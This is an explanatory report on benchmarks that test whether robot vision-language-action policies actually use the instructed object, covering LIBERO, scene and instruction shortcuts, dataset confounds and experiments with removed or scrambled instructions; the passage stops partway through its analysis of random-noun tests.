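# Benchmarks for action grounding in robot foundation models: whether a policy's actions depend on the instructed object

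## What does it mean for a robot's action to depend on the instructed object?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on many tasks, that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. To test such a model, researchers put some objects in front of the robot, give an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and count how often the soup ends up in the basket. The robot can succeed without using the instruction if the soup was always the object to pick up in that scene, or without looking for the soup if it always stood in the same spot. Action grounding means that the robot's action changes accordingly when the instruction names a different object or the named object is moved. Since late 2025, researchers have built a series of benchmarks to measure action grounding, and most of that work exists only as preprints.

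### From instruction to movement

A policy is the trained model that turns camera images, the robot's state and an instruction into movements. Most of the policies under test are vision-language-action models (VLAs), a term Google introduced with its RT-2 model in July 2023. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, RT-2 received a written prompt and one picture from the robot's camera, then returned a short row of numbers: three coordinates for the gripper, three angles for its rotation, and a value for how far to open or close it. After the arm moved a few inches, the model received the same prompt with a new picture, and this cycle repeated dozens of times for a single task.

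Training starts with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to handle images and text together and can often locate a named thing in a photograph. Engineers then train that network on robot demonstrations. For RT-2, workers recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations by steering 13 robots by remote control over 17 months. Newer models add a stage of broader robot training between these two. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes Physical Intelligence's VLA, which started from a web-trained vision-language model, learned from a mixture of web data and data from many robots, and only then specialised in housework. In that mixture, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks. Much of the evidence on action grounding concerns copies of π0.5 that were further fine-tuned on a particular benchmark's demonstrations.

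The inputs of π0.5 are images from one or more cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and the instruction. The output is an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the model looks again. The usual training objective for VLAs is imitation. Write $s$ for what the robot senses, $\ell$ for the instruction, $a$ for the demonstrated chunk and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of demonstrations. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the demonstrated movements as probable as possible:

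$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,\ell,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s,\ell)\big]$$

The formula includes both $s$ and $\ell$, but it doesn't require the network to combine them by finding the named object in the image. Any internal computation that produces the demonstrated movement gets the same score.

A second family, world-action models (WAMs), learns to predict future video as well as actions. Predicting how a scene will develop is meant to help the model act better in it. Some WAMs generate the predicted frames while the robot is running. Others predict video only during training and output actions directly when the robot runs. For the purposes of this report, WAMs have the same inputs and outputs as a VLA, so the same tests apply.

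### LIBERO, the benchmark under most of the tests

Most of these tests modify one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). It has 130 manipulation tasks for a robot arm, each with 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by remote control. It was built to study lifelong learning, or whether a robot that learns tasks one after another can build on the earlier ones without forgetting them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also found that their policies did no better with an encoding of the full task description than with an encoding of a bare task ID, so a label that told the tasks apart was apparently enough.

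Each task has an instruction, a description of which objects are where, and a goal stated as a logical condition, such as the soup being in the basket. The simulator ends the episode as soon as the condition holds. In the common setup, described in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the policy receives the instruction and two small colour images, one from a camera facing the scene and one from a camera on the robot's wrist. It returns seven numbers that control a simulated Franka Panda arm.

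Researchers who evaluate VLAs normally use 40 of the 130 tasks, in four suites of ten. *DIVA* (2026) gives a clear account of the split:

- LIBERO-Spatial has the robot put a black bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction picks one out by its position ("next to the ramekin").
- LIBERO-Object has the robot put a grocery item into a basket. The item differs from task to task: alphabet soup, butter, ketchup, milk and so on.
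- LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement for all ten tasks and varies what the robot has to do with them.
- LIBERO-Long strings several manipulations together.

Ten tasks in Goal start from the same arrangement, so the robot cannot determine its task from the scene alone, though it usually can in the other three suites.

Leading policies now score close to the maximum on the original version of the benchmark. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, reran six released systems, four VLAs and two WAMs, for 6,000 episodes each. The systems averaged between 96.5% and 98.1% over the four suites, and several gaps between adjacently ranked systems were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same model. Wang and colleagues vouch for only three of the six as faithful to the official protocol, and those three averaged between 96.5% and 97.9%. *Vision-Language-Action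 or World-Action?* (2026) lists the WAM LingBot-VA at 98.5%, and *ThinkWAM* (2026) reports 1,974 successes in 2,000 trials, with a perfect score on all ten Object tasks. Such scores show that a policy can carry out the demonstrated tasks in the demonstrated scenes, but not how it picks the object, because in those scenes the instruction, the layout and the remembered location all indicate the same one.

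### Defining the property by intervention

To test what a robot's action depends on, change one input and observe whether the action changes. For language, *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) requires that a valid change of instruction in a fixed scene redirect the robot to the newly named object. The matching test for location is to move the object and keep the instruction the same.

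To keep each object swap valid, Jiang and colleagues held the starting layout, the robot's pose, the type of movement and the destination fixed in their simulated tests. They chose replacement objects that were visible, within reach and had appeared in training, so if the robot fails to go to the new object, the reason isn't that the object is unfamiliar or unreachable. Models like π0.5 generate each chunk of actions from random noise, so two runs with identical inputs can differ. An experimenter therefore has to repeat trials or reuse the same noise before attributing a difference to the instruction.

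The action also has to change to match the instructed object. Suppose a policy succeeds 98% of the time with the proper instruction and 60% of the time with a random sentence. The words evidently have some effect, but the policy can still go to the soup when the instruction names the butter. Finding the object's name in the network's internal state doesn't prove that the action depends on the object either, since information can be present there without affecting how the arm moves.

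Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, supply a useful way to sort the possible changes. Let $a^*(s,\ell)$ stand for what the situation requires: which object, which goal, and where. When an experimenter turns scene and instruction $(s,\ell)$ into $(s',\ell')$, define

$$\Delta_a = \mathbf{1}\big[a^*(s',\ell') \neq a^*(s,\ell)\big]$$

which equals 1 if the required action is different afterwards and 0 if it is the same. Changes with $\Delta_a = 0$ are nuisance changes: a reworded instruction, say, or a soup can of another colour. Changes with $\Delta_a = 1$ are counterfactual changes, and only they can demonstrate action grounding. A policy that repeats its old movement regardless will pass every nuisance test for which the old movement is still good enough. So a high score for robustness to paraphrase is compatible with good understanding of language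 and equally compatible with no use of it at all.

### Three policies that look alike in training

Chen and colleagues write down two idealised policies that can both fit the demonstrations. The first is grounded:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a \mid s,\ell) = \pi\big(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))\big)$$

Here $r(\ell)$ is the object the instruction refers to, and $g$ returns that object's location in the current scene. The action depends on this location, so if the soup moves, the arm goes to its new location.

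The second is a lookup:

$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a \mid s,\ell) = \pi\big(a \mid k(\ell)\big), \qquad k(\ell) = \arg\min_j \, d_\ell\big(f_\ell(\ell), f_\ell(\ell_j)\big)$$

The function $f_\ell$ turns an instruction into a list of numbers, $d_\ell$ measures how far apart two such lists are, and $k(\ell)$ is the index of the training instruction closest to the current one. The policy produces the movement that went with that instruction in training. The right-hand side does not contain the scene $s$. In this instruction shortcut, the policy uses the words to select a remembered movement or location and does not search the image.

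A third policy leaves out the words. Chen and colleagues don't give it a formula, but it fits the same mould with scenes in the place of instructions:

$$\pi_{\text{scene}}(a \mid s,\ell) = \pi\big(a \mid m(s)\big), \qquad m(s) = \arg\min_j \, d_s\big(f_s(s), f_s(s_j)\big)$$

It recognises the nearest training scene and does what the demonstrations in that scene did. This is the scene shortcut.

All three formulas are oversimplified. A real network that has retrieved the wrong movement may still use its cameras to grasp whatever object it finds where that movement ends, so a lookup policy in practice rarely replays coordinates blindly. One network can also have more than one of these tendencies and follow different ones in different trials. The formulas are still useful because their predictions are definite and differ from one another.

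### Soup and butter on a table

In this example, a table has a basket and three marked spots, on the left, on the right and at the back. In the soup scene, a can of soup is on the left, the butter is on the right, and the back spot is empty. Every demonstration in this scene came with the instruction to put the soup in the basket. The policy was also trained on demonstrations with instructions naming the butter, but those took place in another scene, with the butter at the back. Below, the soup is called the training-task object of the soup scene, the left spot is the soup's training place, and the back spot is the butter's training place.

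The table shows where each of the three policies sends the arm in the soup scene and which object is there. The middle rows give results for the same butter test after two other sets of earlier demonstrations, one with the butter on the right and one with it on the left.

| Test in the soup scene | Grounded policy | Lookup policy | Scene-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training: soup named, nothing moved | left (soup) | left (soup) | left (soup) |
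| Instruction removed | no prediction, since there is nothing to look for | the place that goes with whichever training instruction lies nearest to an empty one | left (soup) |
| Butter named; its training place is the back | right (butter) | back (empty) | left (soup) |
| Butter named; its training place is the right | right (butter) | right (butter) | left (soup) |
| Butter named; its training place is the left | right (butter) | left (soup) | left (soup) |
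| Soup named; soup and butter swapped | right (soup) | left (butter) | left (butter) |

Removing the instruction identifies the scene-only policy, because its behavior doesn't change, but we learn little about the other two. A lookup policy might choose the soup by chance if the soup instruction is the nearest match for an empty one. Success without an instruction proves only that the scene was sufficient; the same policy might still follow an instruction when given one.

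The swap separates the grounded policy from both shortcuts, but it can't tell the shortcuts from each other. The soup's training place and the place where the robot always went in this scene are one and the same spot, so both shortcuts send the arm left, and it closes on the butter. An experimenter who sees this knows that the policy did not find the soup. Whether the words or the look of the table sent it left remains open. (The prediction for the scene-only policy assumes that the table still resembles the soup scene after the swap, which is reasonable when only two small objects have changed places.)

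A policy can also pass the swap without using the instruction, so passing is weaker evidence of grounding than it seems. For example, a policy that always reaches for the soup can when it sees this table will still reach it on the right, whatever the instruction. Changing the instruction to name the butter exposes the problem, because the policy still reaches for the soup.

Target replacement, which names another object in an unchanged scene, can distinguish all three only under two conditions. First, the newly named object must be away from its own training place. If the butter is where it was in the demonstrations, a policy that remembers its place goes to the same spot as one that looks for it, so a pure lookup policy gets a full score. Second, the butter's training place must differ from the spot where the robot usually goes in this scene. Otherwise the two shortcuts lead to the same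 place, as they do in the fifth row.

These conditions matter in LIBERO-Object because each of its tasks puts the target at one of only two positions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, therefore ran their target-replacement test on the five scenes that met both conditions, so that the named object, its training place and the scene's usual target were at three different spots. π0.5 went to each of the three at least sometimes, but mostly to the object's training place. The same overlap complicates relocation, because in two of the five relocation tasks the swap moved the named object to the suite's other target position, which π0.5 might have reached by repeating a trained motion. π0.5 reached a relocated object in 42 of 200 trials, but in 14 of those the object was at that other target position, and a stricter count excludes them.

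### Choosing the object and handling it

Most benchmarks report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. For $N$ trials,

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{success}_i]$$

When an experiment changes the instruction, the reader needs to know which goal the simulator checked, because tables report the result as "success" either way. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction and changed the goal to match, so a high score suggests that the policy followed the new instruction. Jiang and colleagues gave their policies random nouns and random sentences but still scored them on the original task, so a high score in that experiment means that the robot carried out the original task without a usable instruction.

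A robot's success rate also depends on both choosing the right object and then grasping, carrying and placing it. If a robot told to deliver the butter goes straight to it but knocks it over, the trial counts as a failure even though the robot chose the right object. Several groups therefore also report a reach rate, the share of trials in which the robot goes to the instructed object, whether or not it finishes the task.

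The two groups define "goes to" differently. Zhang and colleagues take the first moment at which the gripper command switches from open to closed and credit the attempt to the nearest object. For tasks without a grasp, such as pushing a plate, they use the first contact. This mechanical rule seems to work, since in about 30,000 reaches the gripper was more than 15 cm from the centre of the credited object only 71 times. Jiang and colleagues instead count a committed approach or an attempt at manipulation, which includes cases where the robot heads for the right object but never closes its gripper. The two groups' reach rates are therefore only roughly comparable. A robot can also complete the task without being credited with reaching the right object, because it may close on the wrong object first and then recover.

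In Zhang and colleagues' runs, π0.5 failed most of its trials after relocation in both the Object and the Spatial suite. In Object, it reached the named item in only 22% of trials, so its main problem was choosing the right object. In Spatial, it reached the right target in 90% of trials but completed the task in only about half of those. Success rates alone would suggest the same fault in both suites.

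Interpreting a reach rate requires a chance level, the score of a policy that picks at random among the available objects. The LIBERO-Object scenes in Jiang and colleagues' tests hold six candidates, so chance is about 17%. A robot that ignores the instruction could score near that figure. To score near zero, it would have to favor some other object quite consistently, because random picks would sometimes land on the named one. To identify the favored object, Jiang and colleagues report approaches and completed tasks both for the object the instruction now names and for the one it named originally.

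## How can a policy succeed without identifying the object it was told to handle?

Robot demonstrations contain several confounds, which are regularities that predict the right movement as accurately as the named object's location does. A scene may appear with only one task, an object may always be in the same place, an instruction may always be paired with the same movement, or one object may be the usual or only choice. Researchers have tested most of these confounds by changing the training data or the scene. Some also argue that policies neglect instructions because a few word tokens compete with hundreds of image tokens, but there is much less evidence for this.

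### One task per scene

Conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about the task $T$ remains once a cue $x$ is known. The cue can be the look of the scene, $s$, or the instruction, $\ell$:

$$H(T \mid x) = -\sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{T} p(T \mid x)\,\log_2 p(T \mid x)$$

Chen and colleagues take $H(T \mid \ell)$ to be near zero throughout LIBERO, and $H(T \mid s)$ to be near zero outside the Goal suite. In the soup scene, for example, every demonstration has the same task, so its probability is 1 and the entropy is 0. Goal's shared arrangement leaves ten equally frequent tasks open:

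$$H(T \mid s) = \log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

The instruction has to supply those 3.3 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction behaves the same way on average whichever of $k$ tasks the simulator is checking. If no episode can satisfy two goals, the policy's success rates on the $k$ tasks add up to at most 1, so their average is at most $1/k$. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) presents a benchmark designed around this ceiling, which is 10% for Goal. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained without language scored 9.8% on Goal but came within 8 points of its language-trained counterpart on the other suites.

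Goal rules out only the scene shortcut. Its instructions still identify the task, so a policy that memorizes one movement per instruction can get a perfect score.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule, writing $o$ for what the robot observes:

$$P(a \mid o,\ell) \;\propto\; P(a \mid o)\cdot P(\ell \mid a,o)$$

The first factor is what the robot tends to do in this scene. The second is how likely the instruction is, given that the robot did $a$ there. If the second factor is the same for every action, it carries no information about which action to take. In the soup scene, the instruction was always the soup instruction, so the second factor is 1 for every demonstrated action and the product equals the first factor. In Goal, before the arm moves, the first factor gives each of the ten tasks' movements a probability of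 0.1. The second factor is 1 for the movement that matches the instruction and 0 for the other nine, so the instruction raises the probability of the right movement from 0.1 to 1.

No demonstration pairs the soup scene with an instruction naming the butter, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for that combination and can't predict where the arm will go. That depends on how the network extrapolates, which varies between networks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, three VLAs kept going to the scene's usual target, while three models of the π family mostly went to where the newly named object had been in training.

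Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derive how little the training loss suffers when a policy ignores language. With $v$ for the camera image, the information that the instruction adds about the action is

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v,\ell) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

If the entropy of the instruction given the image, $H(\ell \mid v)$, is at most $\varepsilon$, the best policy trained on images alone has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy trained on images and instructions. Xu and colleagues measured this entropy by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a random frame of a demonstration. It was $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ on LIBERO's ten Object tasks and $7.2 \times 10^{-2}$ on their own simulated pick-and-place data, which has randomised scenes and 75 instructions.

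Xu and colleagues treat the second value as high, but a uniform guess over 75 instructions would have an entropy of about 4.3 nats. One likely reason the value is so low is that the frames were chosen at random. Once the arm is halfway to an object, the image shows which object is the target, so only the early frames are ambiguous. If Goal's tasks were ambiguous in only the first tenth of the frames, the average over a demonstration would be 0.33 bits instead of 3.3. A small $\varepsilon$ therefore limits how much training rewards a policy for using the instruction, but it doesn't limit how much ignoring the instruction can lower the success rate, because one wrong choice at the start makes the trial fail.

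It is less clear how far this carries over to large mixed datasets. On two collections of real-robot demonstrations, Lian and colleagues measured an action loss of 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it. They call the two losses comparable, though the first is about 60% higher. *APT* (2026) repeats the entropy argument and attributes the problem partly to the training procedure, in which the part of the network that outputs actions starts from random weights and learns jointly with the pretrained vision-language model.

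### Datasets that each have their own look

Pooling data from many laboratories can tie tasks to scenes even if each laboratory varied its own setup. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, model this with two variables. Let $u$ be something that should determine the action, such as the object's position or the instruction, and let $v$ now stand for something that shouldn't, such as the camera viewpoint. They assume that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each sub-dataset and measure their association in the pooled data by

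$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

For two sub-datasets of equal size that share no values of $u$ or $v$, this becomes

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

where $C$ is the total diversity inside the sub-datasets. With one object and one viewpoint in each, $C=0$ and $\bar I=1$, so the viewpoint gives the object away. With four equally common objects and four viewpoints in each, $C=8$ and $\bar I=1/3$. The viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset the scene comes from, but that is now a smaller part of what the policy needs to know.

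Overlap between the sub-datasets weakens the link itself. Xing and colleagues give the bound

$$\bar I(u,v) \le 1 - \frac{C}{C + (4 - C_{\text{interleave}})}$$

where $C_{\text{interleave}}$ runs from 0, when the sub-datasets share nothing, to 4, when they share every value. The bound needs a further condition on frequencies to hold. Suppose viewpoint A and the soup each make up 90% of one sub-dataset and 10% of the other. The sub-datasets then share every value and the bound is zero, yet viewpoint A still predicts the soup.

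Xing and colleagues found two problems in Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot episodes: low diversity within sub-datasets and large differences between them. Each of the 27 sub-datasets they examined varied far less than common image datasets, and the sub-datasets formed separate visual clusters. When told to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, three policies trained on the pool instead picked up a Coke can, a task that appears only in a different sub-dataset. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say which correlations such policies learned.

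Their controlled experiments provide causal evidence. In LIBERO-Spatial, they paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, then tested the crossed pairs. All three policies, including π0, the predecessor of π0.5, went from no successes to some when they widened the viewpoint ranges or moved them closer together. Adding viewpoints could also hurt performance. When they gave each task its own viewpoint, which raised the total from two to ten, the small VLA MiniVLA fell to zero successes on the crossed pairs.

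They then fine-tuned π0 for a physical arm, using demonstrations of two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. The policy succeeded in 20% of trials when each object was shown from the other's viewpoint. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the success rate to 75%, although the two original objects still appeared from only one viewpoint each in training.

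### One place per object

If the soup is always on the left in training, a policy can learn to reach left without identifying the soup. LIBERO comes close to this because it places each object within a region 2 to 5 cm wide, according to Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*. They put five household objects on a simulated table, told the robot which one to grasp, and gradually enlarged the regions. For each region size, they trained SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with 0.45 billion parameters, on demonstrations with regions of that size and ran 100 test episodes.

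| Size of each object's region | Grasped the instructed object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the instructed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Whole table, 35 × 50 cm | 2% | 12% | 4% |

In the two middle rows, the arm nearly always ended beside the instructed object but mostly failed to grasp it. This suggests that the success rate fell there because of failed grasps, whereas Emukpere and colleagues attribute the fall to a growing failure to select the right object. In the whole-table condition, SmolVLA ended near the right object only 4% of the time, compared with about 20% for a policy that went to one of the five objects at random. SmolVLA had apparently relied on the regions to find any object. Training on 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 made no meaningful difference.

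To test the link between name and place, Emukpere and colleagues ran a second experiment, again using the smallest regions. They trained SmolVLA with each object in three of the five regions, then tested it with the object in the other two. SmolVLA had seen every object and every region in training, but not these pairings. The share of trials in which the arm ended near the instructed object fell from 100% to 2%, and success fell from 44% to 0%. The arm still grasped some object in 31% of trials, down from 57%.

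To take this shortcut, SmolVLA must have used the image to choose among the places where the object had appeared in training. It went to the right place in all of the trials with familiar pairings, while a policy that had memorized a single location for each object would have done so in about a third of them.

### One movement per instruction

If the soup and the basket hardly move between demonstrations, the arm also traces nearly the same path each time, so the instruction is enough to identify the whole movement. Chen and colleagues show why a policy that has memorised this movement can do as well on the usual training objective as one that finds the soup.

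Their argument concerns flow matching, the method by which π0.5 turns random noise into an action chunk. Let $a_0$ be the noise, $a$ the demonstrated chunk, and $a_t = (1-t)a_0 + t\,a$ a blend of the two, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network learns a velocity $v_\theta$ that moves the blend towards the demonstration:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(a_t,t \mid s,\ell) - (a - a_0) \big\|^2$$

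Under a squared loss, the best possible answer is the conditional average

$$v^*(a_t,t \mid s,\ell) = \mathbb{E}\big[a - a_0 \mid a_t,t,s,\ell\big]$$

Now take the extreme case in which every demonstration of instruction $\ell$ contains the same movement $a_\ell$. Solving the blend for $a_0$ and substituting gives

$$v^* = \frac{a_\ell - a_t}{1-t}$$

Across the training scenes, the target action $a_\ell$ depends on the instruction $\ell$ but not on the scene $s$. A lookup policy that stores $a_\ell$ therefore reaches zero loss. A grounded policy also reaches zero loss, because finding the soup in any of these scenes leads to the same $a_\ell$. The loss does not favor either policy.

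Real demonstrations differ by a few centimetres, so a policy that relies only on memory makes a small error. It can correct that error by adjusting its grasp locally, still without finding the named object. The derivation shows that training permits this solution, but a network could still learn the grounded one.

The experiments suggest that more of the same data doesn't help, but more varied data does. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of LIBERO demonstrations used for training from 25% to 100%, with the number of training steps fixed, success after a position swap or a change of task stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks. On a physical arm, spreading 400 demonstrations over four layouts instead of one raised success at new positions from 3 to 30 out of 40 trials. The layouts changed both the objects' positions and the movements, so this result doesn't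 separate the effects of the two confounds.

### The usual object, or the only one

A policy may also favour an object because it was repeatedly the target in the policy's demonstrations. Fang and colleagues gave three VLAs instructions for objects other than the training-task object in LIBERO-Spatial scenes, then repeated the test with the training-task object removed. On average, the share of trials in which the gripper touched the instructed object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The policies evidently favour the training-task object. However, removing it also leaves fewer objects to choose from and makes the scene look less like the training scene, either of which could account for part of the gain.

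LIBERO-Spatial has an extreme form of this bias. The robot moves a black bowl in all ten tasks, so a policy never needs the word "bowl" to tell which kind of object to move. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on extra demonstrations that varied the bowl's destination but never the object to be moved. When the instruction gave a new destination, this policy wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 for the standard model. When the instruction named another object, it still picked up the bowl.

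Neither experiment varied the objects' colour or size, so the idea that conspicuous objects attract the arm remains a conjecture. No experiment is needed to show that a policy can succeed without identifying the object when there is only one feasible choice. If a cabinet is the only thing the robot can act on, a grounded policy and one that ignores the instruction will both open it, so success doesn't show whether the policy used the instruction.

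### Few words, many image tokens

Networks process their input in units called tokens. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 256 tokens, roughly ten times as many as an instruction has, according to *Focusing on What Matters* (2025). Fang and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may weaken the text's influence, but they don't test the idea by varying the ratio of image to text tokens.

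Token counts are a poor guide to influence in at least one related model. In LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that doesn't control a robot, image tokens make up 87.8% of the input, yet text tokens receive 10 to 100 times as much attention, according to *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026). Attention is only a rough measure of influence, however. LIBERO-Goal provides better evidence that having fewer text tokens doesn't by itself prevent the instruction from affecting actions. The training data there made the instruction necessary, and the language-trained policy of Lian and colleagues scored 97.4% with the same network that it used in the other suites.

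A related argument is that the language varies too little. Xu and colleagues point out that each demonstration has many frames but only one instruction, and Hou and Zhao cite an audit that found fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training data were linguistically unique. But Goal's demonstrations also have one instruction for many frames, so this ratio alone can't make a policy ignore language. A direct test of the token hypothesis would change the number of image tokens, keep the demonstrations fixed, and measure how often the arm goes to a newly named object. *Focusing on What Matters* reduces the number of image tokens, but does so to make training more efficient.

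## What happens when the instruction is removed or scrambled?

One way to find out whether a policy needs its instruction is to take the instruction away and count how often the robot still completes the task. The scene, the robot's starting pose and the goal that the simulator checks stay the same, and only the text changes. Researchers have tried several replacements:

- an empty string
- gibberish, such as "fdsgfdsgsd"
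- a generic command, "Do something"
- the original words in random order, or with some of them masked
- the original sentence with random nouns, so that the robot has to pick up the volcano and place it in the umbrella
- an unrelated sentence built from a template, such as "Please inspect the rusty trophy carefully"

A related experiment trains a policy without language from the start. The policy's score shows how much of a benchmark a robot can do from camera images alone, but removing the text from a policy that was trained with it measures how that policy responds to input that was rare or absent in training. The two scores can differ widely.

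### Empty instructions on LIBERO

Fang and colleagues ran three released VLAs on the original LIBERO tasks with and without the instruction: π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts a whole action chunk in one pass. The table's last row comes from Lian and colleagues, who trained one policy with language and another without it. Each cell gives the success rate with the instruction and then without it, in per cent.

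| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 / 83.2 | 98.4 / 98.2 | 97.9 / 10.0 | 94.5 / 85.0 | 97.1 / 69.1 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 / 68.2 | 98.2 / 56.6 | 98.0 / 10.2 | 92.4 / 71.6 | 96.9 / 51.7 |
| π0 | 96.8 / 28.0 | 98.8 / 26.8 | 95.8 / 3.4 | 85.2 / 15.6 | 94.2 / 18.5 |
| Separate policies trained with and without language | 97.8 / 90.2 | 98.8 / 99.6 | 97.4 / 9.8 | 92.0 / 86.0 | 96.5 / 71.4 |

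With Goal's ceiling of 10%, the highest average to expect without language is

$$\frac{100 + 100 + 100 + 10}{4} = 77.5\%$$

OpenVLA-OFT comes within 9 points of this with an empty instruction, and Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy comes within about 6. π0.5's 10.2% on Goal is slightly over the ceiling. Chance would explain the excess, as would the robot finishing the wrong task and then completing the right one.

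OpenVLA-OFT's 98.2% on Object shows only that the policy didn't need the instruction there. Fang and colleagues used a single checkpoint trained on all four suites, and on Goal it scores 97.9% with the instruction and 10.0% without it, so the text clearly decides which task the robot does in that suite. Fei and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from their own blank-instruction test that OpenVLA-OFT disregards language and behaves like a model with no language input.

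Their account of that test is also hard to reconcile with the table. Like Fang and colleagues, they describe OpenVLA-OFT as nearly unchanged on Object, but they report a significant fall only on Long. They suggest that longer tasks depend more on guidance from the instruction. Fang and colleagues found a loss of less than 10 points on Long and a collapse on Goal. Different checkpoints could explain the disagreement about Long, but no checkpoint should score far above 10% on Goal with a blank instruction unless something other than the text reveals the task.

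In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction with gibberish ("fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx") in the scene where a policy had learned to put the salad dressing in the basket. The policy made nearly the same movement as before. They describe this for only one task and give no success rate, and the task comes from the Object suite, where the scene alone is enough to identify the task.

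Results with empty instructions vary widely between groups. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, measured π0.5 at 22% on Object and OpenVLA-OFT at 58% on Spatial, while Fang and colleagues measured 56.6% and 83.2%. Grant and colleagues ran only 50 trials per suite, but sampling error is too small to explain the gap, since a 95% interval around 22% runs from about 13% to 35%. The groups may have used different checkpoints or removed the text differently. Deleting the instruction but keeping the fixed wording around it may affect a network differently from dropping the text altogether.

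The two groups agree on Goal, where Grant and colleagues found 6% for π0.5, 12% for OpenVLA-OFT and 10% for X-VLA, a smaller model with about a billion parameters. X-VLA kept 60% on Object, 48% on Spatial and 28% on Long.

### Training without language on other benchmarks

Lian and colleagues repeated their experiment on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, using 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot. The policy trained without language succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the one trained with it in 47.8%. They attribute the small gap to the similarity of the training and test scenes, which let the network predict actions from the image alone. Even the policy with language failed more than half the time. If many of those failures came from dropped or missed objects, they would hide part of any advantage language gave in choosing the task.

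Lian and colleagues' third experiment gave a very different result. They trained a vision-only policy on two collections of real-robot demonstrations and tested it in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training footage, where it scored near 0%. They call this the key evidence for a scene shortcut, because the policy had fitted its training data reasonably well. But their comparable policy trained with language scored 55.2% on the same benchmark, so language evidently contributed a great deal to its success. The result shows that a vision-only policy can fail in unfamiliar scenes, but it is poor evidence that policies trained with language rely on vision alone.

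### Random nouns and random sentences

Jiang and colleagues compared two kinds of scrambled text on four policies: the VLAs π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and the WAMs FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They used the same starting states for every version of the instruction and always measured success on the original task. The table cells give success rates with the original instruction, with random nouns and with a random sentence.

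| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 |
| FastWAM | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |

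π0.5 barely reacts to random nouns outside Goal, which looks like strong evidence that it doesn't use the names of objects. For the Object suite, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues found the nouns to replace by matching each instruction against a list of 45 words. The list contains "basket", "butter" and "sauce", but not "soup", "ketchup", "milk" or "dressing". If their program followed the published list, an instruction to put the ketchup in the basket lost the basket and kept the ketchup. The name of the target survived in several of the ten tasks, so a high score there doesn't tell us whether π0.5 needed it.

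In Goal, "stove" isn't on the replacement list either, so "turn on the stove" went through unchanged. Even where words were replaced, the rest of the sentence often still identifies the task. For example, "Open the top whale and put the coin inside" is nonsense, but it can still be matched to its task because only one of the ten Goal instructions has that form.

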